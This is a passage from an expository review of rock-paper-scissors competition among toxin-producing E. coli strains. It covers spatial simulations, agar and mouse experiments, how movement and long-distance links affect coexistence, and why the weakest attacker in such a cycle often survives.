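A patch of killers therefore spreads into neighbouring sensitives while losing ground to neighbouring resistants, and sensitives take ground from resistants. The patches appear to chase one another across the grid. Sensitives should displace resistants much more slowly than killers displace sensitives, because the difference in death rates is about a tenth as large.

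Resistants also benefit less from the killing on the grid than in the flask, because a resistant cell can fill only the empty sites it touches. When killers clear a patch of sensitives, the empty sites are next to killers, and killers fill most of them. The proof that the three types can't all hold steady in a mixed population doesn't apply to the grid, because it depends on every type facing the same share of empty space.

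Distance protects the sensitives too. If a band of resistants lies between a patch of sensitives and the nearest killers, the sensitives die at their natural rate of 1/4, even if killers occupy most of the rest of the grid. In the flask, they would die much faster.

In a flask, the whole population goes through the cycle together, so when sensitives are rare, they are rare everywhere. On a large grid, different regions are at different stages. Killers may be wiping out the sensitives in one region while sensitives spread in another, and the survivors can later recolonise the first. A type goes extinct only if it disappears from every region before it can return to any of them.

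As a rough illustration, suppose that each region has an even chance of losing its sensitives in some period and that the regions are independent. With three regions, the chance that all of them lose their sensitives is one in eight. With twenty, it is about one in a million. Real regions are not independent, since neighbouring ones exchange cells, so the true protection is weaker than this. But it explains why the number of separate neighbourhoods matters and not only the number of cells. (How fast cells can move before the neighbourhoods merge into one is a separate question.)

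The order of the death rates does not guarantee coexistence. The team varied the strength of the toxin and the death rate of resistants, ran the simulation ten times for each combination, and counted how often all three types lasted for at least 10,000 epochs. With eight neighbours, they often did over a substantial range of values, while in the mixed version they never did within that range. But the community could collapse even with eight neighbours if resistance or the weapon raised the death rate by too much or too little, although each type still beat one of the others.

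If resistance is almost no burden, sensitives barely gain on resistants, while resistants gain quickly on killers and may eliminate them. If resistance is nearly as great a burden as the weapon, resistants barely gain on killers, who can then overrun the sensitives before anything stops them. So a cycle can fail when one of the three advantages is very small, though they need not be equal.

### The same contest with living bacteria

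The team then tried it with real *E. coli*. The killer strain carried the plasmid for colicin E2. The sensitive strain was nearly identical but had no plasmid, and the resistants were mutants of it that could grow in the presence of the toxin. Before combining all three, the researchers grew them in pairs for 24 hours and compared how much each had multiplied. Their measure of relative fitness was the ratio

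ln(final density of *x* / starting density of *x*) ÷ ln(final density of *y* / starting density of *y*),

which is the number of doublings that strain *x* completed for each doubling of strain *y*. Resistants completed 0.59 doublings for each doubling of the sensitives in liquid, and 0.73 on agar. Against killers, they completed about 1.9 in both settings. For killers against sensitives the team calculated no ratio, but drops of colicin left large clear holes in a lawn of sensitive cells.

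These growth penalties are much larger than those in the simulation, where resistants with almost empty surroundings grow only about 3% faster than killers. The experiment therefore tested the general claim about cycles and local contact, not the model's particular numbers.

The team grew the three strains in three environments. In the flask, the strains grew in shaken broth, and every 24 hours the team moved 1/675 of the culture to fresh broth. The population had to double 9.4 times to regrow after each transfer, or about 66 generations in a week.

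For the static plate, the team placed droplets at 31 points on agar and chose each droplet's strain at random, with a 50% chance of sensitives and 25% each for killers and resistants. After a day's growth, they pressed the plate onto sterile velvet, then pressed fresh plates onto the velvet in the same orientation, which transferred a small sample of cells and preserved the pattern of patches. They used one of the new plates to continue the experiment, one for counting and one for photography.

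The mixed plate differed only in the transfer. The team pressed the grown plate onto the velvet four times, turning it to a new random angle after each press, so that cells from different patches landed on top of one another. They ran three replicates of each of the three environments and matched the total number of cells in the flask to the number on the plates.

| Environment | Where cells grew | Pattern after each transfer | Result after a week |
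|---|---|---|---|
| Flask | shaken broth | none | only resistants detectable |
| Static plate | agar surface | kept | all three at high density |
| Mixed plate | agar surface | scrambled | much the same as in the flask |

In the flask, sensitives fell below the detection limit within about a day and killers within about five days. On the static plate, photographs show resistants moving into killer patches and killers moving into sensitive patches. An empty strip separated killers from sensitives, because the toxin had stopped sensitives from growing there and killers had not yet arrived. Resistants and killers met without a gap, as expected if the toxin does not harm resistants.

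The photographs do not show the third chase, in which sensitives displace resistants, because the two grow to similar densities and look alike. The team inferred it because sensitives did not steadily decline even though killers were taking ground from them. The inference is reasonable, since sensitives had outgrown resistants on agar in the paired tests.

### Why the mixed plate matters most

Comparing only the flask and the static plate would not show that mixing neighbours caused the difference. Shaken broth differs from agar in many other ways, such as how much oxygen the cells get and how far the toxin spreads, and any of these might have favoured the resistant strain.

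The mixed plate rules out most such explanations. Its cells grew on the same agar, at the same temperature and for the same 24 hours as those on the static plate, and they too moved to new plates on velvet. The important difference was that the daily transfer broke up the patches, and killers and sensitives disappeared much as they did in the flask. To survive, they need the pattern of patches to carry over from one day to the next, as well as a surface to grow on.

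Between transfers, cells on the mixed plate still fought only with their neighbours, but scrambling them once every nine or ten generations was enough to destroy coexistence. This was probably because each scrambling put killers in the middle of patches of sensitive cells, which they would otherwise have had to enter from the edge.

The team also tested two other starting arrangements. For the first, they placed the droplets in a new random layout. For the second, they stirred many sensitives and a few killers and resistants into soft agar, then poured the mixture over the plate so that there were no patches at first. In both cases, all three types survived for at least 66 generations when contact stayed local, and only resistants remained when it did not. The second arrangement is more informative because it shows that patches can form by themselves and that killers and resistants can persist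 even when they start out rare.

The experiment's main weakness is that it lasted only a week. The team stopped it because the sensitive strain was producing many new resistant mutants, which showed up as dense spots inside the killer patches. The model includes only three fixed types, and resistance might have handicapped the new mutants less than it did the original resistants. In the simulation, coexistence can end when resistance carries very little handicap, so a longer experiment might have ended differently.

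In a week, one droplet in the centre of an empty plate can nearly cover it, so the three strains had time to meet, and separation alone does not explain their survival. But crossing the plate once is a much shorter test than the ten or more cycles in Durrett and Levin's simulation. The experiment is good evidence that local contact prevents the quick collapse seen in a flask, but weaker evidence that the three strains could coexist indefinitely.

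### Bacteria that move between mice

Two years later, two Yale biologists looked for the same cycle inside living animals. They gave 72 mice the antibiotic streptomycin, which removed the *E. coli* and similar bacteria already in their guts, and then fed each mouse one streptomycin-resistant laboratory strain. They ran two experiments, one with killers that made colicin E1 and one with killers that made colicin E2. Each experiment had 12 cages, and each cage started with one mouse carrying the killer strain, one carrying the sensitive strain and one carrying the colicin-resistant strain. The mice in a cage mingled freely, so bacteria could pass between them, and the researchers identified the strains in their droppings.

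A single strain nearly always dominated each mouse. In effect, each mouse was one patch, and a cage was a grid with three sites.

The E1 experiment ran for 12 weeks with samples twice a week, and the dominant strain changed about a hundred times. (The published counts differ, with "over 98" in one place and 123 in another.) Killers tended to replace sensitives, resistants to replace killers, and sensitives to replace resistants. A statistical test supported all three tendencies at the 95% level.

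The E2 experiment had only 43 changes. The first two steps were again statistically clear, but sensitives disappeared too early to test the third. So the researchers waited until resistants dominated every mouse, then swapped a mouse carrying sensitives into each cage. Sensitives then became dominant in 11 of 16 mice, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.055).

The mice provide fairly good evidence of a cycle, but not of lasting coexistence. In the E1 experiment, killers had disappeared from all but two cages by week seven, and cages ended up with either sensitives or resistants. The researchers attributed this to the small number of neighbourhoods. With three mice in a cage, chance can quickly eliminate a type, whereas the agar plates began with about thirty patches. Wild mice live in groups of 5 to 100 with some movement between groups, which might plausibly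 keep all three types going for longer, but the experiment did not test this.

### Doubts about the mouse result

When the mouse study came out, Blackman reported in *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* that some others were not yet convinced. There are at least three reasons for caution.

Strains sometimes came back after disappearing from a cage. Resistant and sensitive strains each returned nine times, and killers returned 14 times. A new mutation could explain the return of a resistant strain, but is unlikely to explain the return of a killer, which needs a whole plasmid. The researchers thought it more likely that small populations had survived unnoticed in the gut, since they could not detect a second strain that made up less than 1% of a sample. If so, some apparent replacements were only changes in which strain was more common. This weakens the evidence for complete takeovers, but several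 types may also have coexisted in one mouse for longer than the samples showed.

Gillor and colleagues later ran a 112-day experiment with the same kind of mice and the same parent strain, but gave each mouse only one strain. The sensitive strain declined even without a rival, and by the end they could no longer detect it. The strain with colicin E1 held steady, and the one with colicin E2 declined more slowly than the sensitive strain. In the laboratory, sensitive cells from the end of the experiment grew about a third more slowly than those from the start, and more slowly than any of the killer strains. Some of the sensitive strain's losses in the earlier study might therefore have happened without any killing.

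This probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. In the earlier study, each strain on its own was stable for over four weeks, while in the E2 experiment four of the 36 mice changed strains within a week of sharing cages. A general decline of sensitives also cannot explain why sensitives replaced resistants, or why resistants replaced killers. Gillor and colleagues read both experiments as evidence that colicins help a strain persist. Their sample was small, with four mice per strain.

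The third reason is the streptomycin, which removes many of the bacteria that *E. coli* normally lives among. *Deciphering the Role of Colicins during Colonization of the Mammalian Gut* instead used healthy mice with their gut bacteria intact and a strain that naturally makes colicin. A version of that strain without the toxin could still colonise the gut for a sustained period, and so could a sensitive strain, so colicins are evidently not essential for living in a normal gut. They may still determine which of two closely related strains wins there, but the cycle in the antibiotic-treated mice does not show how often they do.

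### How common such cycles are

The flask and plate experiment remains the standard example of the effect, and Bäcker and colleagues use it to introduce their 2026 review of spatial structure in microbes. But the experimenters chose the three strains because they formed a cycle. Local contact can preserve three natural strains in the same way only if they form a cycle too.

Surveys of other bacteria suggest that rock-paper-scissors cycles are rare. *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities* cites experimental communities whose species coexist despite strong competition, yet only 0 to 0.3% of all groups of three formed such a cycle. *Inhibitory interactions promote frequent bistability among competing bacteria* reports none among its strains. If strain A could invade B and B could invade C, A could most likely invade C too. The strains fell into seven ranks,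 with six tied at the top, and every pair among those six was bistable.

These results count against cycles as a general explanation for microbial diversity. They matter less for colicins, because a cycle among close relatives needs only a plasmid and a receptor mutation, and both are common in *E. coli*. Finding bistable pairs doesn't clearly rule out a cycle either, because a test that mixes the strains could miss one that exists when they fight only with their neighbours. In Durrett and Levin's model, for example, killers and sensitives are bistable when mixed, but on a grid the same type wins whatever their starting proportions.

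Natural *E. coli* also fits the simple cycle poorly because sensitive strains are scarce, making up less than 5% of the total in some surveys of mammalian guts. In Durrett and Levin's simulation, they never fell below about 15% after the early swings. Different growth penalties could change those shares, but the cycle alone probably isn't what keeps the strains coexisting when so few are sensitive.

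## How much movement and long-distance contact coexistence can bear

All three *E. coli* strains survived on static agar plates, where cells hardly moved, but mixing the cells once a day was enough to end coexistence. Real populations mostly fall between these extremes, because organisms swim, crawl or scatter their young. How much movement is compatible with coexistence depends partly on whether individuals move short distances often or long distances occasionally.

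### Cells that swap places

Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, added movement to a grid model of three types, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each site holds one individual or is empty. The computer repeatedly picks a random individual and one of its four neighbours, and one of three things can happen:

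- Selection, at rate σ: if one beats the other, the loser dies and leaves its site empty.
- Reproduction, at rate μ: if the neighbouring site is empty, the individual puts a copy of itself there.
- Exchange, at rate ε: the two swap places, or the individual moves into the empty site.

In this model, a kill leaves a gap that any neighbour can fill, so when the population is well mixed, the numbers of each type swing more and more widely until only one type is left. On the grid, selection and reproduction form patches of each type, and agents blur these patches when they exchange places.

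Reichenbach and colleagues define mobility as *M* = 2ε/*N*, where *N* is the number of sites. An individual that swaps places at random needs about a hundred times as many swaps to get ten times as far from its starting point, so the area it explores grows in proportion to the number of swaps. Dividing by *N* accounts for the size of the grid, so *M* is roughly the fraction of the grid that one individual explores in one unit of time. If σ and μ are both 1, that unit is about one generation.

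At low mobility, the patches form rotating spirals. Where the three types meet at a point, A advances on B, B on C and C on A, so all three borders turn around the point in the same direction and wind into spiral arms. A line outward from the centre crosses bands of the three types in a repeating order. The wavelength is the distance from one band of A to the next.

Higher mobility makes the spirals wider. At a mobility of 0.00003 (a grid of 400 by 400 sites with ε = 2.4), the wavelength was 21% of the grid's side. At ten times that mobility (200 by 200 sites with ε = 6), it was 65%, about three times as wide. The wavelength and the speed of the borders both grow with the square root of mobility, so faster movement leaves the pace of the cycle much the same. In both simulations, a border took about 60 generations to travel one wavelength.

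Coexistence ends when the wavelength reaches about 80% of the grid's side, because a whole spiral no longer fits. The whole grid then cycles together, as the population in a flask does. The 200 by 200 simulation suggests that this happens at a mobility of about 0.00045 (0.0003 × (0.80 / 0.65)²).

Reichenbach and colleagues also measured the threshold. They ran 500 to 2,000 simulations on grids from 20 by 20 to 200 by 200 and counted how often two types had gone extinct after *N* generations. As the grid got larger, this share rose towards 100% above a mobility of 0.00045 ± 0.00005 and fell towards zero below it. This threshold applies when selection (killing) and reproduction both happen at rate 1. If reproduction is much slower than killing, the critical mobility falls in proportion to the reproduction rate.

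Even below the threshold, coexistence eventually ends. Weidl points out in *Biodiversity in Spatial Rock-Paper-Scissors Games* (2011), an interactive version of the model, that one type eventually takes over the grid at any mobility. Below the threshold, the time this takes typically grows exponentially with the number of sites, as it does in other stable mixtures, while above the threshold it grows more slowly than the number of sites.

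### What the threshold means as a distance

Mobility is a share of the grid's area, so its square root gives a distance as a share of the grid's side. The square root of 0.00045 is about 0.021, which means coexistence fails once individuals wander more than about 2% of the grid's side in a generation, or about 2 millimetres in a Petri dish 10 centimetres wide.

Small movements in each generation add up. During the 60 generations that a border takes to travel one wavelength, an individual's descendants wander about √60 times as far as in one generation, or 16% of the side. Reproducing along the way carries their type further than wandering alone would.

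The limit on movement depends on the size of the system. In a dish twice as wide, bacteria could wander twice as far per generation before the spirals became too large for it. Strains that coexist across a field might therefore fail to coexist in a flowerpot, even if each individual behaves exactly the same.

Reichenbach and colleagues estimated the critical mobility at about 500 square micrometres per second for *E. coli* in a 10-centimetre dish, with about ten generations a day. Swimming *E. coli* can exceed 1,000 square micrometres per second in very soft agar, but their mobility is much lower in firmer agar. The researchers suggested an experiment with softer agar in each successive dish, until the patterns outgrow the dish and one strain takes over. Their model has three equally matched types and ignores the spread of toxin, so its estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. The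 calculation alone therefore can't show whether the swimmers are above or below the threshold.

### Offspring that land further away

Plants don't swap places with their neighbours, but wind can carry their seeds a long way. Mansfield's (2006) doctoral thesis, *Stability and Evolution in Rock-paper-scissors Ecologies*, models this kind of movement on a grid where individuals stay put. At each step, an individual challenges a random site within a set radius, and if it beats the occupant, its offspring takes over that site. Mansfield counted the generations until a type went extinct.

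A shorter reach greatly prolonged coexistence. On a grid of 100 by 100 sites, the longest of 10,000 runs lasted roughly 90,000 generations with a radius of 22 sites and roughly a million with a radius of 18. The radius made no difference in a control where Mansfield removed the cycle by letting any type take over any other. A short reach therefore helps only because the types beat one another in a cycle.

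A larger grid can make up for a longer reach. For each site added to the radius, the grid's side must grow by about five sites to keep the population equally stable.

These populations tolerate a much longer reach than 2% of the side, probably mainly because Mansfield's winners replace their victims, whereas those of Reichenbach and colleagues only remove them. Szolnoki and colleagues identify removal without replacement as the more destabilising kind of attack, so local contact has less instability to counteract in Mansfield's model. If this explanation is right, the 2% limit is the better guide to toxins and other purely destructive weapons.

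Populations whose offspring could land two or three sites away outlasted those whose offspring could land only on adjacent sites. If A surrounds a patch of B, and B's offspring can't jump past A, the patch usually dies. With a slightly longer reach, some offspring land beyond the ring of A, where they may find C to displace. The longer reach helped most when one type invaded much more slowly than the other two. Patches were then largest, and the fast invaders spread across the grid in thin waves that offspring could easily jump over.

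Mansfield also built a model without a grid, in which individuals are discs scattered over a surface. All three types survived in this model even when offspring could land anywhere, partly because small gaps kept opening where any type could settle. But the types still survived when Mansfield changed the rules so that each offspring fought only one opponent and the gaps disappeared. Extinctions returned only when every individual had exactly the same chance of being the next victim.

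Mansfield's explanation is that individuals in crowded spots are challenged slightly less often than those with more room. The cycle therefore runs a little later in some places than in others, so a type that is scarce in one place is still common elsewhere. Mansfield concludes that real populations should be very stable even if they mix quite freely. This conclusion is too strong for the colicin strains, since two of the three disappeared from the shaken flask within a week. Mansfield suggests that shaking at 125 revolutions a minute made the chances of meeting nearly equal, which is plausible. But the toxin also spreads through a flask, and the disc model includes no toxin.

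### Shortcuts between distant regions

A population can also have mostly local contact and a few long-distance links. Researchers model this by replacing some of the links between neighbours on a grid with links between random sites. These shortcuts let a fight in one region immediately affect a distant one, even though no one moves faster. With enough shortcuts, the regions synchronize and the whole population cycles together.

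The effect of shortcuts depends on whether they are permanent. Szabó, Szolnoki and Izsák, in *Rock-scissors-paper game on regular small-world networks*, found that above a threshold share of permanent shortcuts, the types' total numbers rose and fell in a regular cycle, but all three types survived. With temporary shortcuts, which connect a site to a random partner for a single step, the whole population also began to cycle above one threshold, and above a second, higher threshold the swings grew until only one type remained. Temporary shortcuts are probably more dangerous because they let every site eventually meet every other, which is close to full mixing.

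Keane (2016), in *Resilience, tipping, and hydra effects in public health*, estimated how many permanent long-distance links coexistence can survive. The model has 3,721 individuals of three types on a 61 by 61 grid, each with eight neighbours. In each round, individuals score a point for every neighbour they beat, then switch to the type of the highest scorer in their neighbourhood. All three types lasted for 500 rounds when Keane rewired up to about 3% of the links. Above 3 to 4%, or roughly 450 to 600 of the nearly 15,000 links, one type took over.

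Keane's result is harsher than that of Szabó and colleagues, whose permanent shortcuts led only to a regular cycle. Keane's rules may explain the difference. When everyone copies the local winner at once, a type can spread through a neighbourhood in a single round, and in a population this small a large swing can easily eliminate a type. Keane also ran only one simulation at each level of rewiring. So the figure of a few per cent gives a reasonable idea of how few shortcuts can matter, but it is not a general limit.

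Having more types does not necessarily make a population more resistant to synchronization. Rulquin (2014) reports in *Globally synchronized oscillations in complex cyclic games* that four coexisting types need fewer long-distance links than three before the whole population cycles together. A less uniform network of attacks, however, made synchronization harder.

If so few shortcuts are enough, whole populations should often rise and fall together in nature, where long-distance contact is common. *Biodiversity in models of cyclic dominance is preserved by heterogeneity* (2016) notes that ecologists rarely observe this. Its explanation is that the rate at which one type displaces another varies from place to place, which can let all the types survive despite long-distance links. Earlier work had found that such variation made very little difference on grids without shortcuts. This makes sense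 if variation works by keeping regions out of step, since regions on an ordinary grid are already out of step.

### Individuals that learn when to move

In Reichenbach and colleagues' model, every individual moves at the same average rate whatever is next to it, whereas real animals run from predators and linger near food. *Decoding species coexistence* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps the model's rules for killing and reproduction but lets each type learn how fast to move.

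Individuals learn which speeds to use through Q-learning, a method that keeps a score for each possible action in each situation and updates it with experience. The situation is the number of prey and predators among an individual's four neighbours, which gives 15 combinations. The action is one of seven speeds, from about 1/400 to about 400 times a baseline rate. All members of a type share one table of scores. A kill earns 2 points and surviving a round earns 0.5. Individuals try speeds at random until the scores settle, then follow the table, which no longer changes.

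Jiang and colleagues ran simulations on a grid of 100 by 100 sites, and fewer than 10% of runs ended in extinction at any baseline mobility they tried. When they fixed every individual's speed at the baseline, extinction became almost certain above a mobility of about 0.001.

The learners fled when only predators were nearby, stayed put when only prey were nearby, and moved on when neither was. They rarely chose an intermediate speed. Neighbours that move at very different speeds soon separate, so no spirals formed and the three types were scattered evenly across the grid. The types therefore coexisted without the patches that protected them on agar.

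This weakens the rule that high mobility destroys diversity, because it shows that the critical value applies to individuals that move regardless of their surroundings. It does not show that any amount of movement is harmless. At a baseline mobility of 0.003, well above the critical value, an individual that chooses the slowest speed has a mobility of about 0.000007, far below the critical value. A neighbour can still displace such an individual, because the rate at which two neighbours swap places depends on the average of their choices. The population therefore contains many individuals that hardly move, and they slow down where they are about to make a kill.

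The result also depends on a balance between hunting and fleeing. When Jiang and colleagues raised the reward for a kill to 40, individuals stayed put too often, clumps formed again, and extinctions became more common. When they raised the reward for survival to 40 instead, nearly everyone moved fast, and the population behaved much like one with high fixed mobility. With a different balance of rewards for each type, about 68% of runs ended in extinction.

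Learning can end coexistence that would otherwise have lasted. In one experiment, only A learned, while B and C moved at a fixed rate so low that three non-learning types would normally coexist. A was sometimes so successful that it wiped out B, its prey. B had been C's only enemy, so C then multiplied and wiped out A. The paper gives two figures for how often this happened, 15% and 19% of runs.

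### When the toxin moves and the cells do not

All of these models let individuals or their offspring move, but a colicin can travel without the cell that made it. Kuhn, Junier and colleagues (2023), in *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains*, studied this with a strain that makes colicin A to kill others, a resistant strain and a sensitive strain. They grew equal numbers of the three for 14 days in one-millilitre 3D-printed chambers, where fresh liquid flowed through and the cells could form a film on the floor. They tested three liquids with different ratios of amino acids to glucose at two flow rates, using five chambers for each combination.

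The strains met the requirements for a cycle in all three liquids. Sensitives grew fastest and killers slowest, and fluid from the killers' culture killed sensitives. Yet no clear cycle appeared:

| Amino acids relative to glucose | Outcome over two weeks |
|---|---|
| High | killers above 80% after the first day |
| Intermediate | different strains ahead in different chambers |
| Low | killers never above 10%; sensitives ahead in fast flow, resistants in slow flow |

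Nutrients had such a large effect partly because a colicin is a protein, and cells need amino acids to make it. The share of killers releasing toxin was about ten times higher in the liquid richest in amino acids than in the poorest. Flow helped sensitives by washing toxin away. In slow flow, resistants kept gaining on sensitives for several days after the killers had crashed, apparently because toxin was still in the chamber.

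Few strains went extinct, but populations often fell close to zero, and Kuhn and colleagues think coexistence was only temporary. They sampled each chamber as a whole once a day, so they could have missed cycles that were fast or confined to small areas.

To find out why there was no clear cycle, they simulated a grid on which cells never move and only the toxin spreads. When the toxin spread everywhere at once, sensitives died all over the grid, and resistants could take the space as easily as killers. Either resistants or sensitives then won. When the toxin hardly spread, it killed too few sensitives to help the killers expand. The three types cycled and coexisted for a long time only when the toxin spread at intermediate rates.

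A surface that holds cells in place is not enough for coexistence if their toxin reaches every cell. Kuhn and colleagues think this most likely explains why their chambers showed no cycle, since the films may have been too thin or loose to hold toxin near the cells that released it. The explanation fits the simulations, but measuring how fast toxin spread in the chambers would strengthen it.

Coexistence depends on the amount of toxin as well as its reach. Kuhn and colleagues multiply the toxin each bursting cell releases by the chance that a killer bursts and by the share of toxin that the flow leaves behind. If this product is too high, the first wave of toxin kills most sensitives, and resistants then displace the killers. If it is too low, sensitives outgrow both killers and resistants. An intermediate value favours coexistence, though not if release and removal are both extreme.

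### Refuges, and attacks that reach all of them

Movement can destroy coexistence by making every region go through the cycle at once, but without any movement a type could never return to a region where it had died out. A model that the ecologist Richard Levins published in 1969 shows why some movement is necessary. It divides the world into many patches, each either occupied by a type or not, and tracks the occupied share, *p*:

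rate of change of *p* = *c* × *p* × (1 − *p*) − *e* × *p*

Each occupied patch sends out colonists at rate *c*, and a fraction 1 − *p* of them reach an unoccupied patch. Each occupied patch also loses its population at rate *e*. Gains and losses balance when *c* × (1 − *p*) = *e*, so the occupied share settles at

*p* = 1 − *e*/*c*.

With local extinction at *e* = 0.1 and recolonisation at *c* = 0.25, the type occupies 1 − *e*/*c*, or 60%, of patches at equilibrium. Each occupied patch lasts only ten units of time on average, but the type persists because it founds new populations as fast as it loses old ones. If a disaster reduces it from 60% of patches to 6%, it recovers to 30% after about 15 units of time.

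For a sensitive strain, a refuge is a patch that killers have not reached yet. If killers raise *e* from 0.1 to 0.2, the sensitives' share falls from 60% to 20%, and at 0.25 the sensitives disappear. Too little movement can also eliminate them, because it lowers *c*, and no type can persist once *c* is below *e*. Too much movement synchronizes the patches, an effect the equation leaves out. *Spatial heterogeneity promotes coexistence of rock–paper–scissors metacommunities* (2013) examines this problem in patches linked by migration. In its model, differences between patches can preserve all three types, but only if migration stays below a critical rate.

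The equation also assumes that patches lose their populations independently, so they almost never all do so at once. Suppose instead that each period has a 10% chance of a single attack that wipes out every patch's population, such as a drug that reaches every colony or an exploit of a flaw shared by every machine on a network. Each patch still has a 10% chance of losing its population in each period, so the equation still gives 60%. But the first attack leaves no occupied patch to send out colonists, so *p* stays at zero from then on. The type lasts ten periods on average, and its chance of lasting 50 is about 0.5%.

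Even a small risk shared by all patches can outweigh all the independent risks. If only one in a hundred local losses comes from an attack on every patch, such an attack has a 0.1% chance of happening in each period, and the type survives for about 1,000 periods on average. Increasing the number of patches from 100 to a million would not extend this survival time unless the attack could not reach some of the new patches.

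## Unequal strength and the advantage of holding back

Most models of the cycle give its three types equal strength, but real rivals are seldom evenly matched. The strongest attacker in a cycle often does worst, because it destroys the type that keeps its own enemy in check.

### The weak attacker's share

Frean and Abraham named this effect "survival of the weakest" in 2001. Their basic model, which Mansfield also uses, is a well-mixed population in which the winner's offspring replaces the loser. Let *r*, *s* and *p* be the shares of rock, scissors and paper. Rock invades scissors at rate k_R, scissors invade paper at rate k_S, and paper invades rock at rate k_P. The equations are:

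- rate of change of rock = *r* × (k_R × *s* − k_P × *p*)
- rate of change of scissors = *s* × (k_S × *p* − k_R × *r*)
- rate of change of paper = *p* × (k_P × *r* − k_S × *s*)

Rock holds steady when k_R × *s* = k_P × *p*, and scissors when k_S × *p* = k_R × *r*. Together these conditions give

*r* : *s* : *p* = k_S : k_P : k_R.

Rock's share is proportional to k_S, the rate at which its victim, scissors, invades its enemy, paper. Rock's own attack rate, k_R, determines the share of paper, the only type that attacks rock.

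If rock invades scissors at a rate of 0.2 and the other two rates are 1, the shares of rock, scissors and paper are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 0.2, or about 45%, 45% and 9%. With equal rates, each would hold a third. A weak rock leaves more scissors alive, and the scissors destroy paper, which is the type that destroys rock. Each rock individual therefore makes few conquests (0.2 × 45%, or 0.09 per unit of time) but is destroyed at the same low rate (1 × 9%). Scissors gain as much as rock does, simply because their enemy is weak.

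Extra strength has the opposite effect. The review *Evolutionary games on graphs* uses an example in which one type invades twice as fast as the other two. By the same formula, that type and its victim each hold 25% of the population, and its enemy holds 50%.

The population circles around this mixture without settling there, but its average shares over a full cycle still match the mixture. Rock returns to its starting level after each cycle, so its growth rate must average zero. The average shares of scissors and paper therefore satisfy the same equation as their steady shares.

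None of this helps a weak type outside a cycle. If scissors did not attack paper, k_S would be zero, and rock would gain nothing by sparing scissors. Paper would gain from every fight with rock and lose to none, so rock would die out. With only rock and scissors present, rock wins at any attack rate, though it takes longer when the rate is low.

(Weak types do sometimes win for unrelated reasons. *Truels and strategies for survival* discusses three-way gunfights, where the best shot may not have the best chance of surviving, since the other two have good reason to aim at the best shot first. *The Weak Shall Inherit* describes a strain with colicin A that beat strains with more potent colicins one against one, apparently because their toxins triggered it to make more of its own.)

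### Which type is left at the end

In a finite population, chance eventually ends this kind of cycling, and unequal strength affects which type survives. *Zero-One Survival Behavior of Cyclically Competing Species* (Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues, 2009) reports many simulations of the same model. In populations of more than about 100, the weakest attacker was usually the survivor, and its chance of surviving approaches certainty as the population grows.

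The type that kills the weakest attacker is the rarest on average, so it also comes closest to extinction in each cycle. When rock is the weakest attacker, that type is paper, and once paper is gone, rock eliminates scissors. In a milder case, rock's rate is 0.8 and the others' are 1. Berr and colleagues' approximation then implies that a cycle that reduces paper to one individual reduces the other types only to about five or six in a population of 10,000, and to about 14 in a population of a million. The larger the population, the less likely chance is to eliminate rock or scissors before paper.

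Very small populations behave differently. With one individual of each type, the first fight determines the winner. If rock replaces scissors, for example, only paper can still win. When rock replaces scissors at a rate of 0.2 and the other two replacements happen at a rate of 1, paper wins 9% of the time, and rock and scissors win 45% each. Rock, the weakest attacker, therefore does no better than scissors, its victim.

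Berr and colleagues apply their rule to the flask experiment with *E. coli*. They classify the resistant strain as the weakest attacker because it displaces killers only by growing slightly faster, and this strain survived. The result fits their rule but is only weak evidence for it, because resistants also displace killers in the tipping-point model, which has no complete cycle.

The rule also doesn't hold in every setting. In *Mobility and asymmetry effects in one-dimensional rock-paper-scissors games* (2010), individuals live along a line and swap places with their neighbours. As A and B swapped places more often, the most likely survivor changed from A to B and then to C, even though the attack rates stayed the same.

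Weakness that helps the weak type can also harm the community. Menezes, Moura and Pereira (2019), in *Uneven rock-paper-scissors models*, gave one of three types in a spatial model a lower chance of killing its victims. Coexistence became much less likely once that type had less than about a third of the others' strength.

### Three strains with three toxins

In *Survival of the weakest in non-transitive asymmetric interactions*, Liao, Miano and colleagues (2020) tested the idea with a cycle of three living *E. coli* strains, each of which makes a toxin. Red makes colicin E3, which stops cells from making proteins. Green makes colicin E7, which cuts up DNA, and Blue makes colicin V, which damages the cell membrane. Each strain is immune to its own toxin and to the toxin of the strain it attacks. Red therefore kills Green, Green kills Blue and Blue kills Red, and no victim can harm its attacker.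 The strains grow at similar rates, so the outcome should depend mainly on the toxins.

Liao and colleagues first mixed equal amounts of all three strains and spread them on agar at five different densities, copying the colonies to a fresh plate every 24 hours. Blue ended up alone on four of the five plates. On the fifth, Blue covered nearly everything, but a small patch of Green had survived Red's first attack. Green then spread into Blue's territory and Red into Green's, and all three were still present when the experiment ended after 30 days. Blue also took over when a robot laid out the colonies in a regular grid.

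The strains were then tested in pairs on agar to find out why Blue kept winning. Red eliminated Green before day five, Green eliminated Blue by day six, and Blue needed seven days to eliminate Red. Tests in liquid gave the same ranking, with Red's toxin the strongest and Blue's the weakest.

This leaves two possible explanations for Blue's win, since Blue has the weakest toxin but is also the enemy of the strongest strain. To separate them, Liao and colleagues swapped the second immunity genes, which reversed the direction of every attack without changing the toxins' strengths. Green was now the enemy of Red, the strongest strain, while Blue was still the weakest, and Blue won again. The order of extinctions also fits the formula, since the first strain to disappear in each version was Blue's enemy, which was Green in the original cycle and Red in the reversed one.

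The reversal is a clever and fairly convincing test, although Liao and colleagues ran each arrangement only once at each density. It shows a weak strain taking over, which ends coexistence. Only the fifth plate is evidence that unequal strains can persist together, and that result depended on chance in one small patch.

In Liao and colleagues' simulations, the weakest strain did not always win. They fixed the strengths of the weakest and strongest toxins, varied the strength of the third, and ran 100 simulations for each value. When the third toxin was nearly as strong as the strongest, the weakest strain always won. When it was nearly as weak as the weakest, the intermediate strain usually won. At strengths in between, all three strains could coexist, and starting them in three separate clusters widened that range.

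The strongest strain won only when the strains started in concentric rings, with the strongest in the centre, the intermediate strain around it and the weakest outside. If the intermediate strain destroyed the outer ring early enough, the strongest strain never met its enemy, the weakest strain.

### Growth rates in a spreading colony

A strain's strength in the original colicin cycle includes how fast it grows as well as its ability to kill. In *Chemical warfare and survival strategies in bacterial range expansions*, Weber, Poxleitner and colleagues (2014) varied the growth rates of killer, sensitive and resistant strains. They made one strain at a time produce a red fluorescent protein, which slowed its growth by 13 to 24%. They then placed a small droplet of the mixed strains on agar and let it spread for 48 hours. A strain counted as a survivor if it held at least one stretch of the colony's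 outer edge, where there was still room to grow.

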